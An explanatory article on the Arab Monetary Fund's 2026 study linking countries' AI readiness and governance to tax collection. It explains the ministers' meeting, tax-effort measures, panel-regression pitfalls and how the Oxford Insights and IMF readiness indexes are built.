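# The Arab Monetary Fund's 2026 study of AI readiness and tax collection

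## What was presented to the Arab finance ministers

In autumn 2026 the Arab Monetary Fund (AMF), a regional lender and adviser to Arab governments, presented Arab finance ministers with a study of 114 countries covering 2020 to 2024. The AMF linked AI readiness, meaning how prepared a country or its government is to use artificial intelligence, to stronger tax collection. It also stressed the importance of governance, meaning the quality of public institutions.

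### The AMF and the Council

Arab states founded the AMF in 1976, and it is based in Abu Dhabi. Like the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but on a regional scale, it lends to member governments, gives them technical assistance and trains their officials. In its annual report for 2024, the Arab Monetary Fund (2025) also lists among its tasks research and running the secretariats of two councils, one for Arab central bank governors and one for finance ministers.

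The AMF is a small lender compared with the IMF. Al Bayan's *11.8 مليار دولار تمويلات "النقد العربي" خلال 5 عقود* (2026), a report on the fund's fiftieth anniversary, put its financing since 1976 at more than $11.8 billion. Fahad Alturki, the AMF's director general, estimated about $13 billion, according to Al-Ittihad's *رئيس مجلس إدارة صندوق النقد العربي* (2026). Xinhua's *IMF highlights AI-driven growth potential in Middle East, Central Asia* (2026) reported that the IMF provided about $48 billion to countries in those regions between 2020 and October 2026 alone. The totals cover different groups of countries, but the difference in scale is clear. Much of the AMF's influence on fiscal policy probably comes from advice, training and its participation in the ministers' meetings.

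The Council of Arab Finance Ministers meets once a year. According to a notice from the Arab Monetary Fund (AMF, 2026), the Council's 17th session took place in Abu Dhabi on 28 September 2026. Jordan's finance minister, Abdul Hakim Al-Shibli, chaired the session. The League of Arab States, the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development and the Arab executive directors at the IMF and the World Bank sent observers. The AMF has been the Council's secretariat from the start.

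The draft agenda, the Arab Monetary Fund's *مشروع جدول أعمال الدورة الاعتيادية السابعة عشر لمجلس وزراء المالية العرب* (2026), consists mostly of presentations. The AMF was to give two, one on AI and one on the state of Arab public finances. The IMF was to speak on fiscal rules, the World Bank on financing infrastructure, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on measures against companies that shift profits to low-tax countries. Ministers had to elect a chair and a vice-chair and approve the agenda. The agenda included no decision on adopting a tax measure or committing money to AI, so anything ministers heard about AI and tax was advice.

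### September or October

Accounts of the study date it to October 2026, but the Council did not hold its session that month. The AMF's notices up to 8 October record no later meeting of finance ministers, only a meeting of a task force on financial stability, whose members come from central banks and regulators.

The most likely occasion is the third item on the draft September agenda, an AMF presentation on the opportunities for AI in fiscal policy and public finance, subtitled "use cases and overcoming challenges". The item was kept for the meeting itself, as Gulf Times' *Qatar participates in 17th Meeting of Council of Arab Finance Ministers* (2026) lists AI in fiscal policy among the subjects. Al Bayan described the AMF's talk more narrowly, as being about the uses of AI in tax administration, which is closer to the study's subject.

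The presentation and the study may not be the same work. Neither the agenda nor these press reports mention a comparison of 114 countries. The presentation's title also predates the session. The Arab Monetary Fund's *11th Meeting of The Deputies of Arab Finance Ministries* (2025), an agenda for a meeting of the ministers' deputies on 21 and 22 January 2026, already lists a brief AMF presentation with nearly the same title. A talk about use cases would ordinarily describe how particular tax offices use particular software, whereas the study is a statistical analysis of country scores. The AMF may have added the study's results to an existing talk.

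Ministers most likely heard the study's results on 28 September as part of the third item, and the October date probably refers to the later reporting. The paper's publication date is less certain, and the AMF may not have published it. The AMF's news page had no release on the study as of 14 October, so if the paper came out that month, it did so in the second half or without an announcement.

In June 2026 the AMF published a paper on a related subject that is easy to confuse with the 114-country study. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), number 131 in the AMF's series of economic studies, covers only Arab countries. It compares their governments' AI strategies by computer analysis of the texts and uses the IMF's index of AI preparedness. The paper carries a notice that its views do not necessarily reflect those of the AMF, its board or its members.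 Whether the 114-country study carries the same notice affects whether its findings can be attributed to the AMF itself or only to an economist there.

The finding that AI-ready countries collect more tax is about the general condition of countries, and it could hold even if their tax offices had bought no AI. Ministers could easily conclude that adopting AI had raised the revenue, because they heard the finding at the same session as examples of governments adopting it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) described a plan to move half of federal government operations and services within two years to agentic AI, software that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision. According to Al Bayan, the UAE's finance ministry already uses such technology in budgeting, payroll, procurement and the closing of accounts.

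### What ministers want to raise

The usual measure of tax collection is the tax-to-GDP ratio, which is tax revenue as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Tax effort, a stricter measure, divides the tax a country collects by the tax one could expect from a country with the same economic structure. It adjusts for structure because a poor farming economy with many small informal firms is much harder to tax than a rich economy of large employers.

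A country with a GDP of $200 billion that collects $24 billion in tax has a tax-to-GDP ratio of 12 percent. If countries with a similar income, share of farming and volume of trade collect 16 percent on average, its tax effort is 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75, and closing the gap would bring in another $8 billion a year. A neighbour that collects 20 percent, when countries similar to it average 28 percent, has a higher ratio but a lower tax effort, about 0.71.

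Economists estimate the expected figure in different ways. Some use the average for comparable countries, as in the example, so a country can score above 1. Others use the most that a comparable country could collect. If that maximum were 20 percent, the first country's effort would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 even if it collected the same amount.

The simple ratio has its own weakness, which matters a good deal for oil producers. It changes with GDP even when tax receipts stay the same. If a fall in the oil price cut the same country's GDP to $160 billion while tax receipts stayed at $24 billion, the ratio would rise from 12 to 15 percent. Conversely, the IMF expects the UAE's economy to grow by 7.7 percent in 2027, as Xinhua reported, and tax revenue there would have to grow just as fast to keep the ratio from falling.

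By this measure, Arab countries have long collected little tax. The Union of Arab Chambers' *الإيرادات الضريبية في العالم العربي تشكّل 10 في المئة من الناتج المحلّي* summarises a speech in which Abdulrahman Al-Hamidy, a former head of the AMF, put the tax-to-GDP ratio of the Arab countries combined at about 10 percent on average over a decade, against about 15 percent worldwide. The Arab figure predates Alturki's time at the AMF and is too old to serve as a 2026 average, but it shows the gap that has shaped the discussion, which is about five percentage points of GDP.

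The AMF's diagnosis of the causes is also some years old, but is probably less outdated. In slides for the ministers' deputies in January 2022, the AMF's *رقمنة التحصيل الضريبي* (2022) listed a narrow tax base, low compliance, reliance on traditional tax systems and a need for stronger tax administration. Software might help with compliance and administration, but the tax base is narrow largely because of what parliaments and rulers have chosen to tax by law, and better data analysis cannot change that.

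The Gulf oil exporters differ from the other countries because they have funded their budgets largely from royalties and state companies' profits, much of which statisticians do not count as tax. A low tax ratio in the Gulf therefore primarily reflects a decision not to tax. That policy has been changing. The IMF's *From Resilience to Renewal* (2026), a survey of the past decade, lists value-added tax (VAT, a tax on sales at each stage of production), excise taxes and the global minimum tax on the profits of large multinational companies among the Gulf states' reforms. The UAE's 9 percent federal corporate income tax took effect only in 2023, according to the IMF's *Seeding Fiscal Transformation in the Arab World* (2024). These taxes and their administrations are new, so revenue can rise for several years simply because more firms register and learn to file.

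The UAE also shows how poorly the region fits the study's headline. It is investing heavily to become a global centre for AI but chooses to tax lightly, so it would tend to fall outside the general pattern on a chart of AI readiness against tax-to-GDP ratios. Using tax effort instead would not necessarily solve the problem, because a light tax code also lowers measured effort unless the estimate of expected tax accounts for oil income.

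Oil importers, by contrast, cannot fall back on royalties, and several carry heavy debts. The IMF credits Egypt, Jordan and Morocco with raising revenue through broader tax bases, stronger administration and more use of digital tools, though the effects of these changes are hard to separate because they happened together. Interest costs add to the pressure for such reforms across the developing world. Developing countries' net interest payments rose by 10 percent in a year to a record $921 billion, according to UN figures in the Oman Observer, and 61 of these countries spent more than a tenth of government revenue on interest. For a treasury in that position, better collection is more attractive than higher rates because it raises revenue from people who already owe the money.

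The 2022 slides covered electronic payment and e-invoicing, a system in which firms send their sales invoices to the tax authority electronically. The Arab Monetary Fund (2024) then announced that part of a session at the 2025 Arab Fiscal Forum, a yearly gathering separate from the Council, would cover how AI and machine learning could make tax systems more efficient. By January 2026 the deputies had a session on AI in public finance. The study added statistical evidence to the practical case for AI that this audience had been hearing for more than a year.

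### AI readiness and governance

AI readiness describes how prepared a country is to use AI, not how much it uses it. A country can have fast networks, plenty of engineers and a published AI strategy while its tax inspectors still choose by hand whom to audit. A well-run tax authority can also operate a good statistical model in a country that is otherwise badly prepared.

The economist Mahmoud Mohieldin made a related point in the Oman Observer, arguing that buying ready-made applications does not amount to readiness. His list of what readiness requires includes digital infrastructure, reliable data, investment in people, regulation, ethical safeguards and economic integration. The list is sensible for a government planning its spending, but it creates a difficulty for a study of taxation because several of the items would help a tax office that uses no AI. Reliable data lets officials match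 a firm's declared sales against its customers' purchases, and an educated workforce supplies accountants as well as programmers.

Growth gives finance ministers a second reason to care about readiness. According to Xinhua, the IMF's October 2026 regional outlook estimated that AI adoption could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in the Middle East and Central Asia over the medium term, depending largely on a country's digital readiness. A larger economy pays more tax in dollars even if collection doesn't improve. This benefit is separate from the one the AMF presented to the ministers, and most of it would not show up in the tax-to-GDP ratio, because tax and GDP would rise together.

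Finally, governance includes control of corruption, the rule of law and the effectiveness of government. Researchers usually measure it with ratings that combine expert judgments with surveys of firms and households, so a governance score partly reflects reputation. Tax collection depends on governance even when software flags a company whose declared profits look too low, because an inspector must still investigate without taking a bribe, and a court must enforce the bill if the company refuses to pay.

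The AMF's emphasis on governance can be read in two ways. Good institutions may raise tax collection regardless of a country's AI readiness. Since well-governed countries also tend to be better prepared for AI, governance could then explain the pattern instead of readiness. Or readiness may raise tax collection only where institutions are good enough to act on what the technology finds. Depending on the reading, a minister in a country with weak courts would reach opposite conclusions about whether to buy the software first.

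## The 114-country study: data, method and findings

Little about the study is public beyond its broad outline. Its authors, readiness index, tax measure, control variables, statistical method and coefficients are unknown, as are its precise finding on governance, any separate results for Arab countries and its recommendations.

The AMF's related work does not fill these gaps. The UAE Ministry of Finance's account of the January meeting, *Abu Dhabi hosts the 11th meeting of the deputies of Arab finance*, contains no statistical results. This study did not necessarily use the same index as Bendob's June paper.

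Economists have worked with this kind of data for decades and know where it tends to give misleading results. Most of the difficulties come from the short period covered, how slowly countries change, and the unusual events of 2020 to 2024.

### Five years of data on 114 countries

The study uses panel data, which track the same countries over several years. Each observation is one country in one year, so 114 countries over five years give at most 570 observations. The actual number may be lower, because researchers usually drop a country for any year in which it lacks a readiness score, tax figure or governance rating.

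The 570 observations provide less information than 570 independent ones would. A country's tax ratio and institutions in 2023 are mostly what they were in 2022, so the second observation adds little to the first. Treating all 570 as independent would make the margin of error too narrow. Economists usually correct for this by clustering by country, which accounts for the similarity between a country's observations from year to year. The precision of the result then depends more on the number of countries, 114, than on the number of observations.

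The study covers 114 countries, about three-fifths of the IMF's 191 members. Studies of this kind tend to leave out the poorest countries and those at war, which publish the least data, so Sudan, Syria and Yemen are more likely to be missing than the UAE. If they are missing, the result provides little evidence about the countries with the weakest institutions, where a finding about governance would matter most.

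Researchers can use such data to compare countries with one another or to compare each country with itself over time, and the two methods can give very different results. In an invented example, a rich country's readiness score rises from 70 to 74 on a 100-point scale while its tax-to-GDP ratio stays at 30 percent. Over the same period, a poor country's score rises from 30 to 36 and its ratio from 12 to 12.1 percent. A line fitted through the four points shows about 0.45 percentage points of GDP in extra tax for each point of readiness, but almost all of that slope comes from the gap between the two countries. If the researcher compares each country only with itself, the slope drops to about 0.01.

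For a country with a GDP of $200 billion, a ten-point rise in readiness would be associated with $9 billion in extra tax on the steep slope and about $0.2 billion on the shallow one. Because both slopes are positive, either would support the statement "AI readiness is linked to stronger tax collection".

Fixed effects are the standard way of comparing each country with itself. The researcher subtracts a country's five-year average from each of its yearly figures and fits the line to what remains. This removes the influence of anything about the country that stayed the same throughout, such as its geography, legal tradition or long history of oil wealth. Most researchers also include year effects, which remove changes common to all the countries in a given year.

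If a readiness index has scores for only one year, every country's score equals its own average, so the subtraction leaves zero and a study can only compare countries with one another. Even with yearly scores, a country's readiness may change so little over five years that much of the measured change comes from errors in the index or revisions to how its publisher calculates it. Such noise usually pulls the estimated effect towards zero, so a fixed-effects study that found no effect would not prove that readiness doesn't help tax collection.

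### Readiness, governance and their interaction

A standard fixed-effects regression for this question, which is not necessarily the one the AMF used, would be:

Tᵢₜ = aᵢ + dₜ + b₁Rᵢₜ + b₂Gᵢₜ + b₃(Rᵢₜ × Gᵢₜ) + cXᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, t | The country and the year |
| T | Tax-to-GDP ratio, in percent |
| a | The country's fixed effect, one number per country that does not change over time |
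| d | The year effect, one number per year that is the same for all countries |
| R | AI readiness score |
| G | Governance rating |
| b₁, b₂, b₃ | The coefficients that the researcher estimates for readiness, for governance and for the two multiplied together |
| X, c | Other measured influences, such as income per head or the share of farming in the economy, and their coefficients |
| e | Everything else that moved the tax ratio |

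The regression's interaction term, R × G, lets the effect of readiness depend on governance. One more point of readiness changes the tax ratio by b₁ + b₃G percentage points. If b₃ is zero, the change is b₁ in every country. If b₃ is positive, the change is larger in countries with better governance.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Two countries each have a GDP of $200 billion, but one has a governance rating of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other has 0.8. In both, readiness rises from 40 to 50 and nothing else changes. The table shows their tax ratios under two rules, where T is the tax ratio, R is readiness and G is the governance rating. The rule without an interaction is T = 6 + 0.03R + 10G, and the rule with one is T = 8 − 0.02R + 6G + 0.1(R × G).

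| Invented rule | Governance rating | Tax ratio at readiness 40 | Tax ratio at readiness 50 | Extra revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without interaction | 0.3 | 10.2% | 10.5% | $0.6 billion |
| Without interaction | 0.8 | 15.2% | 15.5% | $0.6 billion |
| With interaction | 0.3 | 10.2% | 10.3% | $0.2 billion |
| With interaction | 0.8 | 15.2% | 15.8% | $1.2 billion |

Under both rules, the well-governed country starts out collecting five percentage points of GDP more. Comparing the two countries only at a readiness of 40 would correctly suggest that governance matters a great deal for tax, but not whether it changes the payoff from AI readiness. Testing that requires a change in readiness. Without the interaction, governance raises revenue by itself, and the ten extra points of readiness are worth $600 million to either treasury. With the interaction, the badly governed country gets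 a third of that amount and the well-governed one gets twice as much.

The distinction would change a budget decision. Suppose the ten points cost $400 million a year in networks, training and software. If there is no interaction, the spending pays for itself in both countries. If there is one, the badly governed country loses $200 million a year, and its finance minister would do better to start with the courts and the inspectorate.

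In the rule with the interaction, the coefficient on readiness, b₁, is −0.02. This is the effect of readiness only in a country with a governance rating of exactly zero, but readers often misread it as a sign that readiness lowers tax revenue. In this example, readiness raises revenue once the rating passes 0.2, and both countries are above that. A minister reading a study with an interaction should therefore ask for the estimated effect at his or her own country's level of governance, with its margin of error, rather than for b₁.

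Fixed effects also make governance's own contribution, b₂, difficult to estimate. Governance ratings barely change in five years, so subtracting each country's average leaves little variation. The interaction is easier to estimate because readiness does change. The researcher can compare how tax collection changed when readiness rose in well-governed countries with how it changed when readiness rose in badly governed ones. But well-governed countries are also mostly rich, and a rich country may gain more from readiness for other reasons, such as having more large firms that keep digital accounts. To separate the role of governance from that of income, the researcher would have to let the effect of readiness vary with income as well.

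Even without controls, the regression estimates 121 quantities from at most 570 observations. These are 114 country effects, four year effects (the fifth year is the baseline) and three main coefficients.

The AMF's stress on governance would fit a large b₂, a large b₃ or both. There are practical reasons to expect some interaction. *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026), a brief from the International Growth Centre (IGC) at the London School of Economics, draws on the centre's survey of AI use in 25 Commonwealth countries. It argues that tax authorities need a strong foundation in data, talent and governance to benefit from digital tools and AI. However, the brief is mainly about how tax authorities run themselves, whereas a national governance rating covers the whole state. If a well-managed tax office in a poorly rated country benefited from AI, it would fit the IGC's argument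 but look like an exception in the AMF's data.

### Wealth, revenue and digital tax systems

The main difficulty in reading the AMF's result as cause and effect is confounders, which are factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome and so create a misleading link between them. The obvious one is national wealth. Richer countries score higher on readiness because they have better networks and more engineers, and they collect more tax because more of their people work for registered employers.

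Fixed effects remove differences between countries that stay constant throughout the study, such as a constant gap in wealth between Denmark and Bangladesh. They don't account for growth during the five years. A country whose income per head rose quickly may have improved its networks and moved workers into registered firms at the same time. Adding income per head to the regression removes some of this effect, but it doesn't account for changes in the economy's structure that income figures miss. If the AMF's study did not use fixed effects, wealth is probably the largest single reason for the pattern it found.

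Causation may also run from tax to readiness, since a government with more revenue can afford data centres, university places and an AI agency. Fixed effects don't remove this problem, because revenue and readiness both change over time within a country. Researchers often try to address it by comparing this year's tax with last year's readiness, since this year's revenue cannot have paid for last year's networks. That would reduce the panel to at most 456 observations. It also helps less than it seems to, because a government that collected a lot this year probably collected a lot last year too, and may have planned its spending around the revenue it expected.

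Some researchers add last year's tax ratio to the regression to account for that persistence. In a short panel, this introduces a distortion called Nickell bias. It arises because the fixed-effects method subtracts each country's average, which already contains last year's figure, and each year weighs heavily in an average of only five. The bias shrinks as a panel gets longer, but five years is far too short to ignore it. Estimators designed for the problem rely on further assumptions that are hard to check with so few years.

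A cleaner solution would be to find something that raised AI readiness in some countries but could not have affected tax revenue in any other way. Good candidates are rare. A new undersea internet cable, for example, improves a country's networks, but it also helps firms trade and customers pay by card, and both can raise tax revenue without any AI.

Ordinary digital reform raises the same problem. The IMF notes in a paper on digitalization in the Gulf economies that electronic filing and digital payment can improve tax collection and compliance. A government that introduces them is probably also building up its data systems and technical staff, so its readiness score would tend to rise in the same years as its revenue. Subtracting the country's average doesn't remove the effect of a reform that happens during the study period, so the researcher has to measure digital tax systems separately.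 In *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Tax Administration and Its Impact on Corporate Tax*, for example, Falana, Adedun and colleagues considered electronic filing and an e-government index alongside government AI readiness.

Electronic filing and payment seem likelier than AI itself to explain much of any real effect in 2020 to 2024. In 2026 the IGC still described the evidence on AI in tax administration as nascent. AI readiness also takes time to raise revenue. A tax office has to buy a system and train staff to use it, inspectors have to audit returns that are already a year or two old, and the taxpayer may appeal before paying. Few countries could have done all of that within five years, whereas electronic filing and payment can bring in money in the year they start.

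### The pandemic and oil prices

The panel begins in the worst year of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it includes no pre-pandemic years. According to the Arab Monetary Fund's *Arab Financial Stability Report 2025* (2026), the world economy shrank by 2.7 percent in 2020 and grew by 6.6 percent in 2021. Swings of that size change the tax-to-GDP ratio even when tax revenue stays the same.

Year effects remove the part of the shock that all countries had in common, but the shock was far from even. According to the same report, output fell in 2020 by 4.0 percent in the advanced economies and by 1.7 percent in the developing ones. Suppose two countries each had a GDP of $200 billion and tax receipts of $24 billion, and that neither receipts nor prices changed. A fall in GDP of 4.0 percent would lift the tax ratio from 12 to 12.5 percent, and a fall of 1.7 percent would lift it to 12.2 percent. This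 difference of 0.3 percentage points would not reflect how well either country collects tax, yet it is as large as the whole gain from readiness in the invented example without an interaction.

Tax receipts also fell during the pandemic, and many governments let firms postpone payments, which moved revenue from 2020 into later years. It is therefore hard to predict whether the pandemic made the link between AI readiness and tax collection look stronger or weaker. A simple check is to drop 2020 and see whether the result holds, though 2021 was not a normal year either. A researcher could also control for the length of lockdowns and for tourism, which collapsed in some countries and mattered little in others.

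Countries with good digital systems could also keep their tax offices working while staff were at home during lockdowns. The regression would rightly include this benefit of readiness, but its estimate would then be a poor guide to what readiness is worth in a year without lockdowns.

Oil prices are a more serious problem for an Arab audience. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $42 a barrel in 2020 and about $100 in 2022. Year effects remove only the average influence of this rise across the 114 countries, but the rise affected exporters and importers in opposite ways. In exporters that earn oil income through royalties and state companies, GDP in current prices rose sharply while tax receipts did not, so the tax ratio fell. In exporters that tax oil companies' profits, receipts also rose, sometimes faster than GDP.

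In the Gulf states, high oil prices probably worked against the AMF's finding, because they pushed down tax ratios while those countries were investing in AI. A researcher who ignored oil would therefore underestimate any benefit from readiness between 2020 and 2022. After 2022 the oil price fell back to around $80, and ignoring it would overestimate the benefit. The best remedy is to divide non-oil tax revenue by non-oil GDP. Where countries don't publish those figures, the researcher can let the effect of the oil price depend on how much oil each country exports, or exclude the large exporters and check whether the result changes.

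### New taxes in the Gulf

Several Gulf states changed their tax laws during the years the study covers. Saudi Arabia raised its VAT from 5 to 15 percent in July 2020. Oman introduced VAT at 5 percent in April 2021, and Bahrain raised its rate from 5 to 10 percent in January 2022. The UAE introduced a corporate tax in June 2023. Changes like these raise revenue whether or not a country is ready for AI.

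Saudi Arabia charged 5 percent VAT for half of 2020 and 15 percent for the other half, an average of 10 percent, and then 15 percent throughout 2021. All three VAT changes therefore each raised the average rate by five percentage points within the study period. If VAT applied to purchases worth 30 percent of GDP, an invented but plausible figure, each change would bring in roughly another 1.5 percent of GDP. That is two and a half times the largest gain in the table of invented figures above.

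The UAE's corporate tax probably matters much less, despite its prominence, because most of the first round of revenue came in during 2025, after the study's data end. Companies have nine months after their financial year ends to file and pay, and the first taxable year for companies using the calendar year was 2024.

Country effects cannot control for these reforms because the tax rate changed partway through the period, and year effects cannot because each government acted in a different year. If readiness scores in the Gulf were rising at the same time, which is likely given the region's heavy investment in AI, some of the revenue from higher VAT rates would look like an effect of readiness. Adding each country's VAT and corporate tax rates to the regression is a straightforward fix, since those rates are public. It still leaves out changes in exemptions and thresholds, which are harder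 to express as a single number.

The VAT increases in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain should distort the full-panel results only modestly. The three countries supply at most 15 of the 570 observations, and other countries changed their taxes too, some of them downwards. Results for Arab countries alone would be much more fragile. The Arab League's 22 members would give at most 110 observations, and fewer once the countries without data drop out. In a group that small, the three VAT increases could produce most of an apparent effect of AI readiness. An Arab finance minister would do well to ask the AMF to rerun the regression without those three countries before relying on such a result.

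## What AI readiness indexes measure

The two main candidates for the unnamed readiness index in the AMF's 114-country study are the annual Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. The Oxford index is more likely because the study covers 2020 to 2024 and that index has scores for each of those years, while the IMF has published scores only for 2023.

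### The Oxford Insights and IMF indexes

Up to its 2024 edition, the Oxford Insights index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) widened it to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, so it also covers schools, hospitals and private industry. The older design matters more for the AMF's study, whose period ended just before the change.

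Oxford Insights collects some of the data itself, such as whether a government has an AI strategy, and takes the rest from bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank. When a figure is missing for a country, Oxford Insights uses the average for similar countries, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, a review of the 2024 dataset. The score of a country that publishes few statistics can therefore rise or fall because the figures for similar countries changed.

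The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a note on the index's method, lists 29 indicators from eight institutions. Some are counts, such as broadband subscriptions or science graduates, and others come from opinion surveys. The IMF uses the latest year available for each indicator, and most of the note's links to the World Economic Forum's survey lead to data from 2017 to 2019. Part of a "2023" score therefore seems to be based on data from before the pandemic.

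| | Oxford Insights, 2024 edition | Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | IMF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Government; technology sector; data and infrastructure | Policy capacity; governance; AI infrastructure; public sector adoption; development and diffusion; resilience | Digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics |
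| Indicators | 40 | 69 | 29 |
| Weights of the main parts | Equal | 10 to 25 percent each | Equal |
| Countries | 188 | 195 | 174 |

World Bank economist Mandon (2025) preferred the IMF index in *Beyond the AI Divide*, partly because the IMF faces more public scrutiny than Oxford Insights, a private consultancy, and partly because the Oxford Insights index covered only public services. That narrower focus would be an advantage in a study of tax collection, which is government work.

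### From indicators to a score

The IMF first rescales each indicator so that the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 1. A country with a figure of x scores (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest). For example, if fixed broadband subscriptions ranged from 0 to 50 per 100 people worldwide, a country with 40 would score 0.8.

The IMF then averages the indicators within each dimension, and averages the four dimensions to get the total. As Mandon explains, each dimension contributes at most 0.25. Bendob reports UAE scores of 0.152 for digital infrastructure, 0.151 for innovation and 0.171 for regulation, and a total of 0.628, which leaves 0.154 for human capital. The UAE thus gets 68 percent of the possible points for regulation and about 60 percent for each of the other three dimensions.

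Because the dimensions have equal weights but different numbers of indicators, the weights of individual indicators vary widely. Each of the ten digital infrastructure indicators makes up 2.5 percent of the total, while each of the two regulation indicators makes up 12.5 percent. The IMF tested an alternative, principal component analysis, which combines indicators according to how they vary together, and reports equivalent results. This is reassuring about the overall scores but doesn't reduce the influence of the regulation indicators.

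Oxford Insights now weights its pillars unequally. The weights in the table below reproduce the totals that Iida and colleagues published for Saudi Arabia (71.57) and Estonia (69.56), and give the UAE a total of 69.86.

| Pillar | UAE score, out of 100 | Weight | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 73.00 | 10% | 7.3 |
| AI infrastructure | 73.77 | 25% | 18.4 |
| Governance | 72.50 | 15% | 10.9 |
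| Public sector adoption | 97.27 | 15% | 14.6 |
| Development and diffusion | 57.34 | 25% | 14.3 |
| Resilience | 43.15 | 10% | 4.3 |

The choice of weights can change how countries rank. With equal weights, Estonia would move ahead of Saudi Arabia, 75.1 to 74.8.

### Different ranks for the same country

In 2023 the UAE ranked 18th on the Oxford index, as Ghazal reported in the newspaper Aletihad, but 36th on the IMF index, according to the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. Since the year is the same, the gap comes mainly from what the two indexes cover. Oxford Insights concentrated on the government, and the UAE's government is strong in digital matters. In the 2025 edition of the Oxford index, the UAE ranks second in the world for public sector adoption and fifth for AI infrastructure.

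The IMF looks at the whole economy, where the UAE stands out less. In its paper on digitalization in the Gulf, the IMF estimates that AI specialists make up 1.7 percent of the Gulf workforce, compared with 5.4 percent in the European Union. The region has about two AI PhDs per million people, and the OECD average is 25.

The differences are larger for some other Arab countries.

| Country | Oxford Insights 2025, of 195 | IMF 2023, of 174 |
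|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | 45 |
| UAE | 19 | 36 |
| Egypt | 52 | 110 |
| Morocco | 86 | 96 |
| Lebanon | 117 | 105 |
| Iraq | 128 | 157 |
| Libya | 134 | 166 |
| Syria | 165 | 150 |

Egypt ranks 34 places ahead of Morocco on one index and 14 places behind it on the IMF's. Part of the reason is Egypt's policy planning. It updated its AI strategy in 2025 and is one of only four countries with full marks for policy capacity on the first index, while Morocco scores 23 out of 100. With Morocco's score on that pillar, Egypt would lose 7.7 points and drop to 69th, still well ahead of Morocco. The rest of the gap probably reflects the IMF's older data and its greater attention to basic conditions such as internet access. Egypt scores only 0.091 out of a possible 0.25 for digital infrastructure on the IMF index.

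Swapping one index for the other would therefore change which Arab countries count as "ready". If the AMF's result holds with only one index, it may depend on something particular to that index, such as its weighting of published strategies.

### Readiness and actual use

Neither index measures whether a tax authority uses any AI. The press often overlooks this difference between readiness and use. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025), for example, presented Saudi Arabia's Oxford rank as a sign of rapid progress in adopting AI across public services.

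The name of the "public sector adoption" pillar suggests this reading. Iida and colleagues say it covers digital policies that encourage trials of AI, and wider use of AI that works, as shown by a government's ability to deliver services online. A government could score well on online services with good websites and electronic forms, so the score mixes AI with ordinary digital reform, which can raise revenue by itself.

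The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* comes closer to measuring use, because its scoring includes how far governments use AI in their operations, policymaking and public services. But the data come from a survey of OECD countries and don't cover Germany or the United States, so they could not support a study of 114 countries. They do show how wide the gap between plans and practice can be. The OECD found that nearly all its member countries have a strategy for AI in government, but only 13 of 36 offer training on using AI in public services.

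### Governance and tax inside the indexes

The IMF index already contains governance ratings. One of the two entries under regulation and ethics combines government effectiveness with voice and accountability, a rating of political participation and free expression. These two ratings make up an eighth of the total score if the IMF averages them into one indicator, or a sixth if it counts them separately.

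Suppose two countries differ only in their governance ratings, which are 0.3 and 0.8. With governance making up one-eighth of the readiness score, the second country scores about 0.06 higher. A study that did not control for governance would attribute to readiness some of the extra tax that better institutions bring in.

Including a separate governance rating largely solves that problem, but it creates another if the regression also has an interaction term. If S is the average of the other parts of the index and G is governance, then readiness is ⅞S + ⅛G, and readiness times governance is ⅞(S × G) + ⅛G². The G² term has nothing to do with AI. But if tax collection rises faster at high levels of governance than at low ones, that term could make AI readiness appear to work better in well-governed countries even if it doesn't.

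Researchers can check for this by dropping the regulation dimension and averaging the other three. The UAE's score would fall from 0.63 to 0.61. Countries with weak institutions but good networks would gain.

The older Oxford editions have a similar overlap, since their government pillar drew on World Bank ratings of government effectiveness and regulatory quality. The "governance" pillar in the 2025 edition instead covers principles and rules for AI. China scores 91 on it, while New Zealand, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, scores 72. Choosing another index would not necessarily avoid the overlap. AFD, the French development agency, describes an index of countries' potential for AI investment that also has a governance category.

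Some of the IMF's indicators are also tied directly to tax. A country scores higher if it has low tariffs, but tariffs are a tax, so cutting them can raise readiness and reduce revenue. A country also scores higher if its government spends more on education as a share of GDP, and governments that collect more tax can afford to spend more. The tariff link would weaken the AMF's finding and the education link would strengthen it, even if AI played no part.

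The IMF index follows national wealth closely. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32 (Vota, 2026, *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*). Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic factors and found that life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the best predictors of a country's score in 2023. The index therefore largely measures long-run development, which also raises tax collection.

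### Changes between editions

China rose from 23rd in the 2024 Oxford index to 8th in the 2025 edition. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's strength in AI, but Oxford Insights also changed its method in 2025, replacing its three pillars with six and adding 29 indicators. Oxford Insights would have to rescore 2024 by the new method to show how much China had changed.

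Smaller changes occurred during the period the AMF studied. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the number of indicators rose from 39 to 40 and the number of countries fell from 193 to 188, judging by the figures in Ghazal's report and The Tashkent Times. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, includes a note on updated data, new weights and changes in the number of countries with the rankings in its own technology readiness index. That index is one of the inputs to the IMF's index.

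Errors can also change scores. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January. The Philippines moved from 49th (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*) to 43rd, and the UAE from 23rd to 19th. Saudi Arabia's score rose 1.8 points from the 69.79 that Credit Libanais had reported, and an error of that size matters in a fixed-effects study. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) also needed corrections within two weeks, though its publisher called them minor.

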